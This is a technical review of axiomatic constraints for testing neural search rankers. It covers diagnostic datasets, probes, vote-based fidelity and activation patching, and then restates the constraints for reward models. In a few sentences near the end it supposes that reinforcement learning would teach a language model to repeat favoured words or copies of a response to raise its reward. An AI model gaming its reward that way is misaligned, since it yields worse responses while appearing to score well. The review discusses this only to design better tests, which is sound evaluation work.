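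The alternative is a diagnostic dataset, a set of test cases that all meet one constraint's precondition. *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (Rennings, Moraes and Hauff, 2019) builds such datasets from WikiPassageQA, which contains 4,154 questions about 861 Wikipedia articles split into six-sentence passages. The datasets need no relevance judgments, because the constraint specifies which passage should score higher.

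The constraints needed rewriting first, because not one question and set of passages in WikiPassageQA met the precondition of any of the four original constraints that they chose. For TFC1, the work went as follows:

1. The original constraint applies to a query of one word and two documents of equal length. The document with more occurrences of the word must score higher.
2. An extension allows queries of any length. One passage must now contain every query word more often than the other passage does.
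3. A relaxation loosens this precondition. The passages need only be roughly equal in length, with a difference of at most δ words. The first passage must contain each query word at least as often as the second, and must contain more query words in total.
4. A program goes through every question and every pair of passages from the matching article, and keeps the pairs that meet the relaxed precondition.
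5. The ranker scores both passages. Its satisfaction rate is the share of pairs in which the first passage scores higher.

Loosening the length condition alone would have produced only six cases out of about 19 million combinations of a question and two passages. The full relaxation produced 3,488,746 cases, including 353,621 in the test set.

The relaxation also admitted some doubtful cases. Rennings and colleagues set no value for δ because they considered passages of six sentences similar enough in length, but according to the thesis, the passages range from 11 to 1,332 words. The researchers also kept stop words in the questions, since "what" and "why" can be informative. One of the questions is "What is the occurrence of granite?" If two passages have the same counts of all these words except that one contains an extra "the", the relaxed TFC1 requires that passage to score higher, though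 hardly any reader would insist that it should.

The other three datasets test TFC2 (diminishing returns), M-TDC (rarer words count for more) and LNC2. TFC2 needs three passages in which each query word's count changes by the same amount from the first to the second as from the second to the third. M-TDC needs two passages with the counts of a rarer and a more common query word swapped. LNC2 needs passages made of repeated copies of another passage, which ordinary articles don't contain, so Rennings and colleagues generated them by repeating passages two, three or four times, up to 240 words.

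### Six rankers on Wikipedia passages

Rennings and colleagues tested BM25, Dirichlet (which they call query likelihood) and four neural rankers from 2016 and 2017. A ranker that scored at random would satisfy the constraints in about half the cases.

| Ranker | MAP | TFC1 | TFC2 | M-TDC | LNC2 | LNC2, with copies in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
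| Query likelihood | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Duet | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| DRMM | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| aNMM | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The query likelihood row is a check on the test itself. Query likelihood provably satisfies TFC1 and TFC2 whenever the documents being compared are equally long, even when the constraints are extended to longer queries. Yet it fails 13% of the TFC1 cases and 37% of the TFC2 cases. These failures must come from the length differences that the relaxed constraints allow. A neural ranker's score of 0.56 on TFC2 therefore looks less alarming, since query likelihood scores only 0.63 despite always satisfying the original constraint.

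Rennings confirmed the cause by sorting the cases by length difference. When the three passages were exactly equal in length, BM25 and query likelihood both satisfied every TFC2 case, but the test data contained only 21 such cases. Allowing a difference of up to 10% of the longest passage gave 10,085 cases, and dropping the limit gave 183,898. Requiring equal lengths would have left far more cases for TFC1, with 3,019 pairs.

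Length differences cannot explain the results for LNC2, because its precondition specifies the lengths exactly. The neural rankers usually lowered a passage's score when it was repeated several times. They had never seen such texts in training, and adding copied passages to the training data raised the rate at which each of the four satisfied the constraint, though none reached half. BM25 surprisingly failed a fifth of these cases, even though it satisfies LNC2 whenever its IDF weights are positive. Negative weights for stop words may explain the failures.

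Across the six rankers, MAP and the average satisfaction rate had a correlation of 0.44. With so few rankers, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be significant at the 5% level. Individual comparisons are also mixed. For example, aNMM ranks better than query likelihood but has a lower satisfaction rate on every constraint. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) argues that four simple constraints cannot fully explain neural rankers' decisions, and combines 20 instead.

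Duet had the lowest TFC1 rate, so Rennings tried to repair it by retraining it on an equal mixture of ordinary training pairs and TFC1 pairs. Its TFC1 rate rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but the rise in MAP from 0.25 to 0.27 was not significant. A cruder way of adding the pairs raised the TFC1 rate to 0.75 but lowered MAP to 0.20, so a ranker can evidently learn to satisfy a constraint while getting worse at its task.

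### The same constraints on web questions

Rennings repeated the experiment on MS MARCO, a much larger set of questions that people typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, with passages from web pages. He tested three classical and six neural rankers, and the correlation between MAP and the average satisfaction rate was −0.36, which was also not significant. On TFC1, however, BM25 satisfied 54% of the cases with a MAP of only 0.20, while MatchPyramid, which had the best MAP at 0.33, satisfied 35%. DRMM and aNMM, with a MAP of 0.32, satisfied 20%.

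The relevance judgments help explain the reversal. In TFC1 pairs with exactly one relevant passage, the constraint favoured the relevant passage 88% of the time on WikiPassageQA but only 35% of the time on MS MARCO. A ranker that followed the relaxed constraint on MS MARCO's web questions would usually have put the wrong passage first.

Length accounts for part of this, because a longer passage can contain more query words. Without a limit on length, the relaxed TFC1 therefore tends to favour longer passages. Passages that answer the question are longer than average in WikiPassageQA, at 147 words against 135, but shorter than average in MS MARCO, at 59 words against 79. In the test data, the constraint favoured the relevant passage in 36% of the MS MARCO pairs when any length difference was allowed, and in 51% when the lengths were equal.

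Even when the passages were equally long, TFC1 did no better than chance on these pairs. The choice of passages probably contributed. For each question, Rennings took the 50 passages that query likelihood ranked highest, then added a labelled answer if none was among them. The non-relevant passages therefore matched the question's words well, but some relevant ones were included despite matching poorly. In such a set, a higher count of the question's words is weak evidence of relevance, even if it is stronger evidence in the collection as a whole.

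### Nine constraints for DistilBERT

The neural rankers in these experiments predate BERT, a 2018 language model that interprets each word in its context and that greatly improved ranking. *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (Câmara and Hauff, 2020) tested DistilBERT, a smaller version with 66 million parameters, on 3.2 million web documents and the queries from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track. Query likelihood fetched 100 documents for each query, and DistilBERT reordered them after reading the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. This raised nDCG from 0.26 to 0.36.

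Câmara and Hauff added LNC1 and four more constraints to the four earlier ones. TP, a term proximity constraint, favours documents in which query words are closer together. The other three, stated informally here, concern meaning. STMC1 favours documents whose non-query words are closer in meaning to the query. STMC2 requires exact matches to count for at least as much as related words, and STMC3 favours documents that cover more of the query through related words. Câmara and Hauff measured closeness of meaning with GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Where a constraint required equal lengths, they allowed a difference of ten words.

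They also checked the constraints against human relevance labels, using the cases that contain a relevant document. The table's second column shows how often the order the constraint requires matched the labels. The last two columns show satisfaction rates on the full diagnostic datasets.

| Constraint | Match with relevance labels | Cases behind that figure | Query likelihood | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
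| TFC1 | 0.91 | 1,416 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| TFC2 | 0.29 | 17 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| M-TDC | 0.82 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LNC1 | 0.50 | 138,399 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LNC2 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TP | 0.18 | 20,559 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| STMC1 | 0.44 | 19,666 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| STMC2 | 0.63 | 70,829 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| STMC3 | 0.35 | 1,626 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

DistilBERT ranks far better than query likelihood, yet on most constraints it does about as well as random scoring. Câmara and Hauff expected it to do well at least on the constraints about meaning.

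The second-column figures for M-TDC (0.82, or 9 of 11 cases) and TFC2 (0.29, or 5 of 17) come from too few cases to be useful. It is also unclear what a match would mean for TFC2, which compares gaps between scores instead of ordering two documents. The low figure for TP rests on more than 20,000 cases, so chance cannot explain it.

On LNC2, DistilBERT nearly always gave the repeated document a lower score, which is far from random. It ranked 6% of the cases correctly according to the paper's text, but the table gives a rate of 0.00. Câmara and Hauff point out that lowering the score can be defended because a second copy contains no new information, although that would justify an equal score more easily than a lower one. Whether a reward model should lower its score for repetition depends on what users want from a response.

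### A faulty ranker, a wrong constraint or a faulty test

Câmara and Hauff conclude that the existing constraints are not suitable for analysing BERT, which could explain the low rates. DistilBERT might instead have real faults that its overall quality hides, or the rewritten constraints might no longer test what the originals described. No single explanation fits all nine constraints.

The test for LNC1 is almost certainly faulty. The original constraint compares a document with the same document plus one word that is not in the query. The paper's formal statement requires only that the two documents have equal counts of the query words and that some other word occur exactly once more in the second. Two unrelated documents can meet this precondition in both directions, since one may contain an extra "river" and the other an extra "Tuesday". Each such pair enters the dataset twice with opposite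 required orders, so any scorer without ties satisfies exactly half of these entries. Query likelihood, which provably satisfies the original LNC1, has a rate of 0.50, as do DistilBERT and the relevance labels.

The rewritten version of STMC3 is also wrong, at least as printed. In the original, a document consists of one query word repeated, and replacing one repetition with a word related to the other query word must not lower the document's score. The rewritten version requires a document with more exact matches to score higher than one whose other words are closer in meaning to the query, which reverses the original preference. Query likelihood does well on this version because it counts only exact matches, and the relevance labels support the opposite order in 65% of cases.

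The figures for TP suggest that its cases differ in something besides distance. Query likelihood's rate of 0.39 is far from random over three million cases, although Câmara and Hauff describe it as essentially random because the formula ignores word order. Documents whose query words are close together must also differ from the others in length or word counts, which affect the formula. The original constraint avoids this problem by moving words around within one document, which keeps the counts and the length the same.

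STMC1 may fail because of how it measures meaning. Câmara and Hauff divided the test queries into three groups by how many of the query's words appeared in the relevant document. DistilBERT beat query likelihood in all three groups, most clearly where few words matched. DistilBERT therefore makes some use of meaning, even though its STMC1 rate is 0.50. Câmara and Hauff suggest that GloVe's fixed word lists capture a different kind of similarity from the one DistilBERT learned.

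A model can also satisfy constraints about meaning more often and still rank worse. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) examines a collection of arguments on which BM25 ranks better than neural models. The neural models still satisfied STMC1 and STMC2 more often than BM25 did, which suggests that these constraints matter little on this collection. The paper also notes that constraints designed for neural rankers are still missing.

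The strongest evidence of a real fault in DistilBERT concerns TFC1. Query likelihood satisfies 99% of the cases, so the ten-word tolerance barely distorted the test, and the required order matches the relevance labels 91% of the time. DistilBERT satisfies only 61% of the cases, well below both figures. But only 1,416 of the 119,690 cases contain a relevant document. In almost all the others, both documents are non-relevant, so their order has no effect on nDCG. DistilBERT could order such pairs almost at random and still put the relevant document first. The paper does not give DistilBERT's rate on the 1,416 cases alone, which would show whether the violations harm its rankings.

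## Richer tests and explanations of neural rankers

Câmara and Hauff's results for DistilBERT suggest that constraints based on query word counts miss much of what a neural ranker responds to. Some researchers therefore tested for properties that BM25 cannot detect, such as word order and factual accuracy. Others kept the old constraints and measured how much of a ranking the constraints could explain together, or looked inside the network for parts that count query words.

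### How a probe works

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *ABNIRML*, tested 11 rankers with sets of cases that they call probes. Each case has a query and two documents that differ mainly in one property. They built the cases in three ways:

- Measure and match. As in most of the earlier diagnostic datasets, a program searches a test collection for two documents that agree on one measured property and differ on another.
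- Text manipulation. A program edits a document, for instance by shuffling the words in each sentence, and pairs the result with the original.
- Dataset transfer. The pairs come from a dataset made for another purpose, such as sentences that annotators rewrote in a more formal style. If the dataset has no queries, the program usually takes a noun phrase that occurs in both texts.

A case counts as +1 if the ranker scores the first document higher by more than a threshold δ, −1 if it scores the second higher by more than δ, and 0 otherwise. The probe's score is the average over all cases. A score of +0.54 could mean that 77% of cases were +1 and 23% were −1, or that 54% were +1 and the rest were 0. For paraphrases, where neither text should score higher, the probe's score is the share of cases in which the two texts' scores differ by more than δ.

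MacAvaney and colleagues set the threshold δ separately for each ranker, at the median score gap between neighbouring documents in its top ten results. A difference therefore counts only if it is large enough to change many real rankings. The diagnostic datasets had no such threshold, so a tiny difference in score counted as much as a large one.

They tested significance with a paired t-test on the two documents' raw scores, requiring p < 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter for multiple comparisons. The t-test depends on the size of the score differences, while the probe score depends mainly on their direction, so the two can disagree. Word Mover's Distance, a method that compares texts by the similarity of their words, had a probe score of +0.91 on one probe with 17,938 cases, but the result was not significant. A few extreme raw scores could explain this. On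 another probe, with 178,252 cases, a probe score that rounds to zero was significant.

### Preferences and faults

The table shows results for four of the rankers. "BERT" is a standard ranker built on the BERT model, T5 is the large version of a later language model, and ColBERT compares the query and the document word by word. A positive score means the ranker prefers the text described in the first column. The last column gives the result a reasonable constraint would require.

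| Text | BM25 | BERT | T5 | ColBERT | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More query words, equal length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.53 | +0.53 | positive |
| Irrelevant sentence added | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 | zero or negative |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.76 | negative |
| True answer instead of a false one (organisations) | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.38 | +0.19 | positive |
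| Formal instead of informal wording | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.07 | none |
| Summary instead of full article (CNN) | +0.37 | +0.16 | −0.54 | −0.33 | none |

The probes on formality and summaries have no correct answer, since someone checking a single fact may want the summary while someone writing a report may want the full article. MacAvaney and colleagues therefore present their probes as ways of "describing model behavior, rather than evaluating models". A probe becomes a constraint only when someone specifies which result is right and for which users.

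The first row is close to TFC1. DistilBERT's 61% on that constraint would be +0.22 on this scale. BERT's +0.54 is much better, since it means at most 23% of cases went against the constraint. The models, documents and tests all differ. This test ignores stop words and small score differences, and either change could remove false alarms.

Another probe shows that neural rankers can detect differences in relevance beyond query-word counts. Among documents with equal counts of the query words, T5 scored +0.53 for preferring the more relevant one, while BM25 scored −0.03.

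Adding an irrelevant sentence gives a much better test of LNC1, the constraint on padding, than comparing unrelated documents. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020* reports only mediocre agreement with LNC1 on real document pairs, even for BM25. The manipulated pairs differ only in the added sentence, and the neural rankers still tend to score the padded document higher. A general preference for long documents cannot explain this, because BERT, T5 and ColBERT all scored about zero on a probe that varied length among equally relevant documents. MacAvaney and colleagues warn that website owners could exploit the fault by padding their pages.

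The same probe isolates the effect of padding less well on ANTIQUE, a collection of answers to open-ended questions, where BM25 also scored +0.25. Padding can raise a BM25 score only if the added sentence contains a query word or the query contains a word with a negative weight, so some of the ANTIQUE cases tested something other than padding.

Shuffling whole sentences had a much smaller effect than shuffling words, with scores of −0.14 for both T5 and ColBERT. SBERT, a language model that had no training in ranking, scored only −0.06 when the words were shuffled. The strong sensitivity to word order therefore seems to come from training the models to rank.

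Paraphrasing a text changed its score by more than δ, the usual gap between neighbours in the top ten, in 82% of cases for BERT, 85% for ColBERT and 88% for T5. The figure for BM25 was 60%, mainly because the paraphrases differed in length. These figures are hard to compare across rankers, because a ranker that gives its top ten documents nearly equal scores has a small δ, which its score changes will exceed more often.

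For the factuality probe, a program replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type and length, such as one organisation with another. T5's scores ranged from +0.14 for people to +0.38 for organisations, which MacAvaney and colleagues attribute to knowledge from its original training. However, Word Mover's Distance, which only measures how similar the words in the question are to those in the passage, scored +0.34 on organisations. T5 may be using some of the same word associations, so a ranker's preference for true answers is weak evidence that it checks facts.

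Some preferences arise by chance in training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained the BERT ranker five times with different random seeds. Its score for text without stop words and punctuation ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, and its score for CNN summaries from −0.42 to +0.15. A result from one trained copy may therefore not hold for another with the same data and design.

### Reconstructing a ranking from votes

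A ranker can satisfy every constraint in a test and still base most of its decisions on something else. Suppose a ranker obeys TFC1 in the 7% of pairs that meet its precondition and orders all other pairs by publication date. Its violation rate is zero, but someone predicting its decisions from TFC1 would be right on those 7% and would have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of 53.5%. Prediction accuracy therefore shows how much the constraints leave unexplained, which a violation rate can't show because it covers only the cases to which a constraint applies.

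Völske and colleagues measured this accuracy in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*. They used an idea from Hagen and colleagues, who in 2016 had turned 23 constraints into votes and used them to reorder search results. Some combinations significantly improved BM25's rankings. Völske and colleagues instead used the votes to reconstruct rankings that already existed:

1. A ranker orders up to 1,000 documents for a query.
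2. A program takes every pair of documents from the top 20 and a random 1% of the other pairs.
3. For each pair, each of 20 constraints votes 1 for the first document, −1 for the second, or 0 if it has no preference. TFC1, for example, votes only if the lengths differ by at most 10% and the counts of query words by at least 10%.
4. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 128 decision trees, learns from nine tenths of the pairs which votes go with which order.
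5. The forest predicts the ranker's order for the remaining tenth. The share of correct predictions is the fidelity, and guessing gives 0.50.

They repeated this for 100 queries on each of two collections. On Robust04, a collection of mostly news, fidelity was 0.66 to 0.78 for three classical rankers and 0.67 to 0.72 for three neural rankers that predate BERT rankers. On the web documents of MS MARCO, it was 0.60 to 0.64 for the classical rankers, and 0.59 and 0.61 for two BERT-based rankers.

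BERT's low fidelity is weak evidence that it ranks by unknown principles, because BM25 reaches only 0.64 on the same collection even though the constraints cover everything it uses. Much of the lost fidelity must therefore come from the votes. A vote is the same whether a document has one extra match or fifty, and many constraints rarely produce a vote. On Robust04, the length condition in the term frequency constraints held for only about 7% of pairs, and LNC1 applied to 9%.

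A further experiment gives better evidence that the neural rankers use something the 20 constraints miss. Völske and colleagues added the orderings of classical rankers as extra votes. Fidelity rose above 99% for each classical ranker when the forest had the votes of the other two, but only moderately for the neural rankers. Whatever the neural rankers add is therefore missing from the classical formulas too. Völske and colleagues suggest new constraints on timeliness, style, readability and users' past preferences.

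For both classical and neural rankers, fidelity was high when the ranker gave two documents very different scores and poor when the scores were close. Many of the decisions near the top of the ranking, where users look first, are close. For the query "piracy", the forest correctly predicted 82% of the decisions of DRMM, a neural ranker, but mainly because of pairs beyond the top ten.

The "piracy" example also shows that a predictable ranking can be a poor one. The assessors wanted documents about piracy at sea, but most of DRMM's top ten were about illegal copying of software and other material, and its nDCG for this query was only 0.29. Across all the Robust04 queries, the correlation between fidelity and nDCG ranged from 0.16 to 0.26 for the neural rankers.

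High fidelity does not mean that a ranker satisfies the constraints either. One of the most useful votes came from DIV, a constraint that prefers documents less similar to the query. Völske and colleagues think the forest probably used this vote in reverse, since classical rankers favour similar documents. Another useful vote, PROX4, rewards query words that occur close together. It helped to predict BM25, which ignores word positions, because a document with all the query words close together must contain all of them. A simpler model such as logistic regression would show the direction in which it uses each vote, which a random forest does not, but its fidelity would probably be lower.

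### Does the network count query words?

Votes can predict a ranker's decisions without matching how it makes them. *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities* (Wallat, Beringer and colleagues, 2023) studied the computation itself by training small classifiers to predict a passage's BM25 score from the internal values of BERT rankers at each layer, or processing stage. It did the same for other properties, such as similarity of meaning. The middle layers usually gave the best predictions. Successful predictions show that the network contains the information, but not that the information affects its output.

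Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, changed the internal values and recorded what happened to the score. The technique is called activation patching. They applied it to TAS-B, a small ranker based on DistilBERT:

1. Take the query "average snowfall nyc" and a document on the subject. Append "snowfall" to one copy and the filler word "a" to another, so that the lengths stay equal.
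2. Run the ranker on both copies and record the scores and internal values.
3. Run it on the filler copy again, but replace the output of one component with the value recorded from the "snowfall" copy.
4. Calculate how much of the gain returns: (patched score − filler score) / (snowfall score − filler score).

If the filler copy scores 80 and the "snowfall" copy scores 84, a patched score of 83 gives a value of 0.75. A component with a high value carries much of the effect of the extra word.

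TAS-B has 72 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Chen and colleagues found four heads that restored the full gain or more for documents near the top of the ranking, but almost none of it for documents near the bottom. Two of the four, in early layers, connected the added word to its other occurrences in the document, as a counting mechanism would need to do. Disabling the heads significantly reduced performance.

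The test used the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when the word was added. The results therefore describe how TAS-B responds when an extra match has a large effect on the score, and don't measure how often it obeys TFC1.

Two replications narrowed the finding. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads when they appended the query word to the document. When they put it at the start, three of the four had the lowest impact of all the heads. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After they corrected this, only three of the heads stood out, and their effect was negative when the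 query word came first. The heads clearly respond to repeated words, but they don't count query words in general.

Savolainen and colleagues also tried to trace LNC1. Adding one irrelevant word did not reliably lower TAS-B's score, so they doubled the document's length with repetitions of "guantanamo". Even then, they found no heads with an effect comparable to that of the four term-frequency heads. Patching only works if the ranker already follows the constraint in most cases, because otherwise there is no consistent change in score to trace.

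Van Marken and Petcu ran into the same problem with TFC2, the constraint on diminishing returns. They appended a query word repeatedly and measured the effect of each copy. The second copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and the eleventh in 39%, although TFC1 requires every copy to raise it. They removed these cases before looking for heads that follow TFC2, so their evidence for such heads covers only the cases in which TAS-B behaved as expected. The violations may not be faults, since a document that ends in eleven copies of "snowfall" looks like spam and a search engine could reasonably rank it lower.

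### A version of BM25 inside a cross-encoder

TAS-B processes the query and the document separately, while a cross-encoder reads them together and can match their words directly. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced the computation in one cross-encoder, a version of the small language model MiniLM. They used path patching, a more precise method that isolates the effect of one component on another. Their document pairs tested term frequency, diminishing returns, length and matches on related words, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec".

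Lu and colleagues found 13 attention heads that link query words to identical or related words in the document. Disabling these heads reduced the average score of documents with an added query word from 5.1 to −4.4. Heads in a later layer collect the matches, and most of them attend more to rarer words. The weight for rarity appears to come from the embedding table, which turns each word into numbers. When they edited one component of this table to make a query word count as rarer, the score of a document made up of that word generally rose.

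They then built a simple formula from the strength of the matches and the rarity weights, and fitted it to the cross-encoder's scores on 12 datasets. The formula's scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The formula also reached 88% of the cross-encoder's average nDCG, but that figure is less impressive because each query had only ten documents to rank, and a formula with random inputs reached 69%.

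Lu and colleagues think this explains why BERT does so badly on individual constraints. If a ranker combines several principles, one can outweigh another in any given pair of real documents, so they recommend testing constraints in combination. The low fidelity of the 20 votes suggests that combining constraints is not enough if the votes leave out the size of each difference. Lu and colleagues' formula included the sizes, but it also used values from inside the network, which an outside tester would not have.

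The mechanism may not be the same in other cross-encoders. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared MiniLM with two larger BERT rankers on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. All three have heads that match query words to document words. Those in the early and middle layers match identical words, and those in the last layers match words with related meanings. But the models differ in how they turn the matches into a score. MiniLM seems to rely on signs that a document is irrelevant, while the other two rely on signs that it is relevant.

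### Rankers built on large language models

Published tests of large language models against the classical ranking constraints are hard to find, and recent work has mostly studied these models as rankers in other ways. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) examines a method that ranks documents by how much attention the model gives them while processing the query, and finds that the signal is spread unevenly across layers. *MechIR* (2025) provides software for activation patching in neural rankers, which could make it easier to repeat the TAS-B experiments on other models.

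The form of a ranker's output limits which constraints a tester can use. Some of these rankers give each document a numerical score, but others only label it relevant or irrelevant. With labels alone, most pairs would tie, and TFC2 would be untestable because it compares the sizes of two gains. A generative reward model that only picks the better of two responses has the same limitation, because its output doesn't show how strongly it prefers that response.

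## Restating constraints for reward models

A tester often knows how a score should change when the response changes, even though nobody knows exactly what score the response deserves. For example, replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower the score, whatever it was before. The tester can't call a single score of 7.2 right or wrong, because Bradley–Terry training gives meaning only to differences between scores.

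Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Suppose it returns a distance of 34 from c to a, by way of b. On a large network, confirming that distance is hard. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. If either check fails, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true distance.

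Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes such a rule as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. IR constraints have the same form, with the precondition as the input relation. A tester writes the rule once and can then generate any number of cases without labelling them. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) defines such a rule as a necessary property of a correct program. Fang and colleagues described their constraints the same way.

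Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy* with CheckList, a method for testing a model one ability at a time with three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers, much like the pairs in RewardBench. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. Directional tests make a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make a model rate its sentiment as more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1, and one commercial model still failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

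### Four kinds of constraint

For a reward model r(x, y), let y′ be an edited version of the response y, and let ε be a small tolerance.

- **Invariance:** |r(x, y′) − r(x, y)| ≤ ε. Replacing "e.g." with "for example" should barely change the score.
- **Direction:** r(x, y′) < r(x, y) if the edit does harm, or r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) + ε if it merely shouldn't help. Changing the boiling point of water at sea level from 100 °C to 90 °C must lower the score. Adding an empty sentence must not raise it.
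- **Diminishing gain:** r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) > r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁). If y₀, y₁ and y₂ explain a rule with no, one and two worked examples, the first example should add more than the second.
- **Consistency between judgments:** this applies to a judge that reads two responses together and returns P(y₁, y₂), the probability that the one listed first is better. Swapping the order must give P(y₂, y₁) = 1 − P(y₁, y₂). The judge must also be transitive, so if it prefers y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃, it must prefer y₁ to y₃.

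A scorer that gives every response a 5 satisfies every invariance constraint and every "shouldn't help" constraint, so a set of tests also needs some constraints that require the score to change. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for language models used as judges, and one of its examples has the same weakness. The test adds a belittling remark to a neutral text and requires that the toxicity score not fall by more than ε. A judge that overlooked the remark would pass.

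### Which ranking constraints survive

A ranking function treats query words as evidence of what a document is about. In a response they are weaker evidence, because the language model has already read the prompt, and reinforcement learning can teach it to repeat any word the reward model favours. People also read a response from beginning to end, whereas TREC counts a document as relevant if any part of it is. These differences change most of the constraints:

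| Constraint on a ranking function | Constraint on a reward model |
|---|---|
| TFC1: more query words raise the score | Repeating the prompt's words must not raise the score |
| TFC2: each further match adds less | Each further example or reason adds less, if the prompt sets no number |
| TDC: rarer query words count for more | None |
| TFC3 and LB2: covering both query words beats repeating one | Answering both parts of a request beats answering one part twice |
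| LNC1: padding must not raise the score | The same |
| LNC2: copying must not lower the score | Copying must not raise the score |
| TF-LNC: growing only by extra matches raises the score | Growing only by repeating the prompt's words must not raise the score |
| STMC2: exact matches count for at least as much as related words | Replacing one of the prompt's words with a synonym must not change the score |

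TDC has no counterpart for reward models because it used a word's rarity only as a substitute for its importance. For the prompt "Suggest a quick dinner without peanuts", suggesting a dish with peanuts is worse than suggesting one that takes an hour to cook, because peanuts could make the user ill. The number of documents that contain the word "peanuts" doesn't matter. A tester can still write a constraint for this case, but must justify it from the request.

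The constraints on coverage transfer best to reward models. For Lv and Zhai's query "computer virus", a document that matches both words should rank above one that matches only one of them. Similarly, when a prompt asks about the cost and the safety of a treatment, a response that answers both questions should score higher than one that answers only one.

The synonym constraint needs exceptions. A response about a Python function must use the function's exact name, and a legal term may have no true synonym.

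### Duplicated answers

Take the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and the response "100 °C." Now paste in a second copy, so that the response reads "100 °C. 100 °C." If y is the original and yy the doubled version, LNC2 would require r(x, yy) ≥ r(x, y). For a response, one wants the opposite:

r(x, yy) ≤ r(x, y)

A scorer can satisfy both constraints only if it gives the two versions the same score. Fang and colleagues deliberately left redundancy out of LNC2, but a reward model should account for it, since the second copy takes time to read and adds nothing.

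BM25 would be a poor reward model because repeating an entire response raises its score. Suppose a response of average length contains one of the prompt's words once. With the usual settings, the word adds 1.00 times its IDF to the score. If the average length stays fixed, the word adds 1.07 times its IDF when the response is written twice and 1.14 times when it is written ten times, approaching 1.16 with more copies. The score rises because BM25 only partly penalizes the added length. Few web pages consist of copies of themselves, but reinforcement learning would teach the language model to write such responses.

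DistilBERT, by contrast, broke LNC2 in nearly every case that Câmara and Hauff tested, but a reward model that behaved this way would satisfy the new constraint. Satisfaction rates from the ranking literature therefore can't be applied to reward models without checking what each constraint required.

The precondition has to exclude prompts that call for repetition, such as a request for a song with a chorus. It should also cover only word-for-word copies of the whole response, because repeating part of a response may improve it, as when a manual repeats a safety warning before each dangerous step.

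### What Bradley–Terry training leaves open

Adding a number b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x does not change the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that share a prompt. Training on such pairs therefore cannot determine this offset, which may differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the offset also does not change the optimal language model in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. That model gives each response its starting probability times exp(r(x, y) / β), rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The offset multiplies all the probabilities for a prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

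An edit to the response leaves the prompt as it was, so a tester can compare the two scores directly. If the tester paraphrases the prompt, b(x) may change too. These scores are invented:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| First paraphrase | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The first paraphrase lowers both scores by three points and changes nothing about the choice between A and B. The second moves each score by only 0.8 but reverses the preference. A constraint that required similar raw scores, with a tolerance of one point, would flag the harmless change and pass the harmful one. A constraint on paraphrased prompts should compare the gaps instead:

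| [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] | ≤ ε

Here x′ is the paraphrase. A weaker version requires only the same ranking under both prompts.

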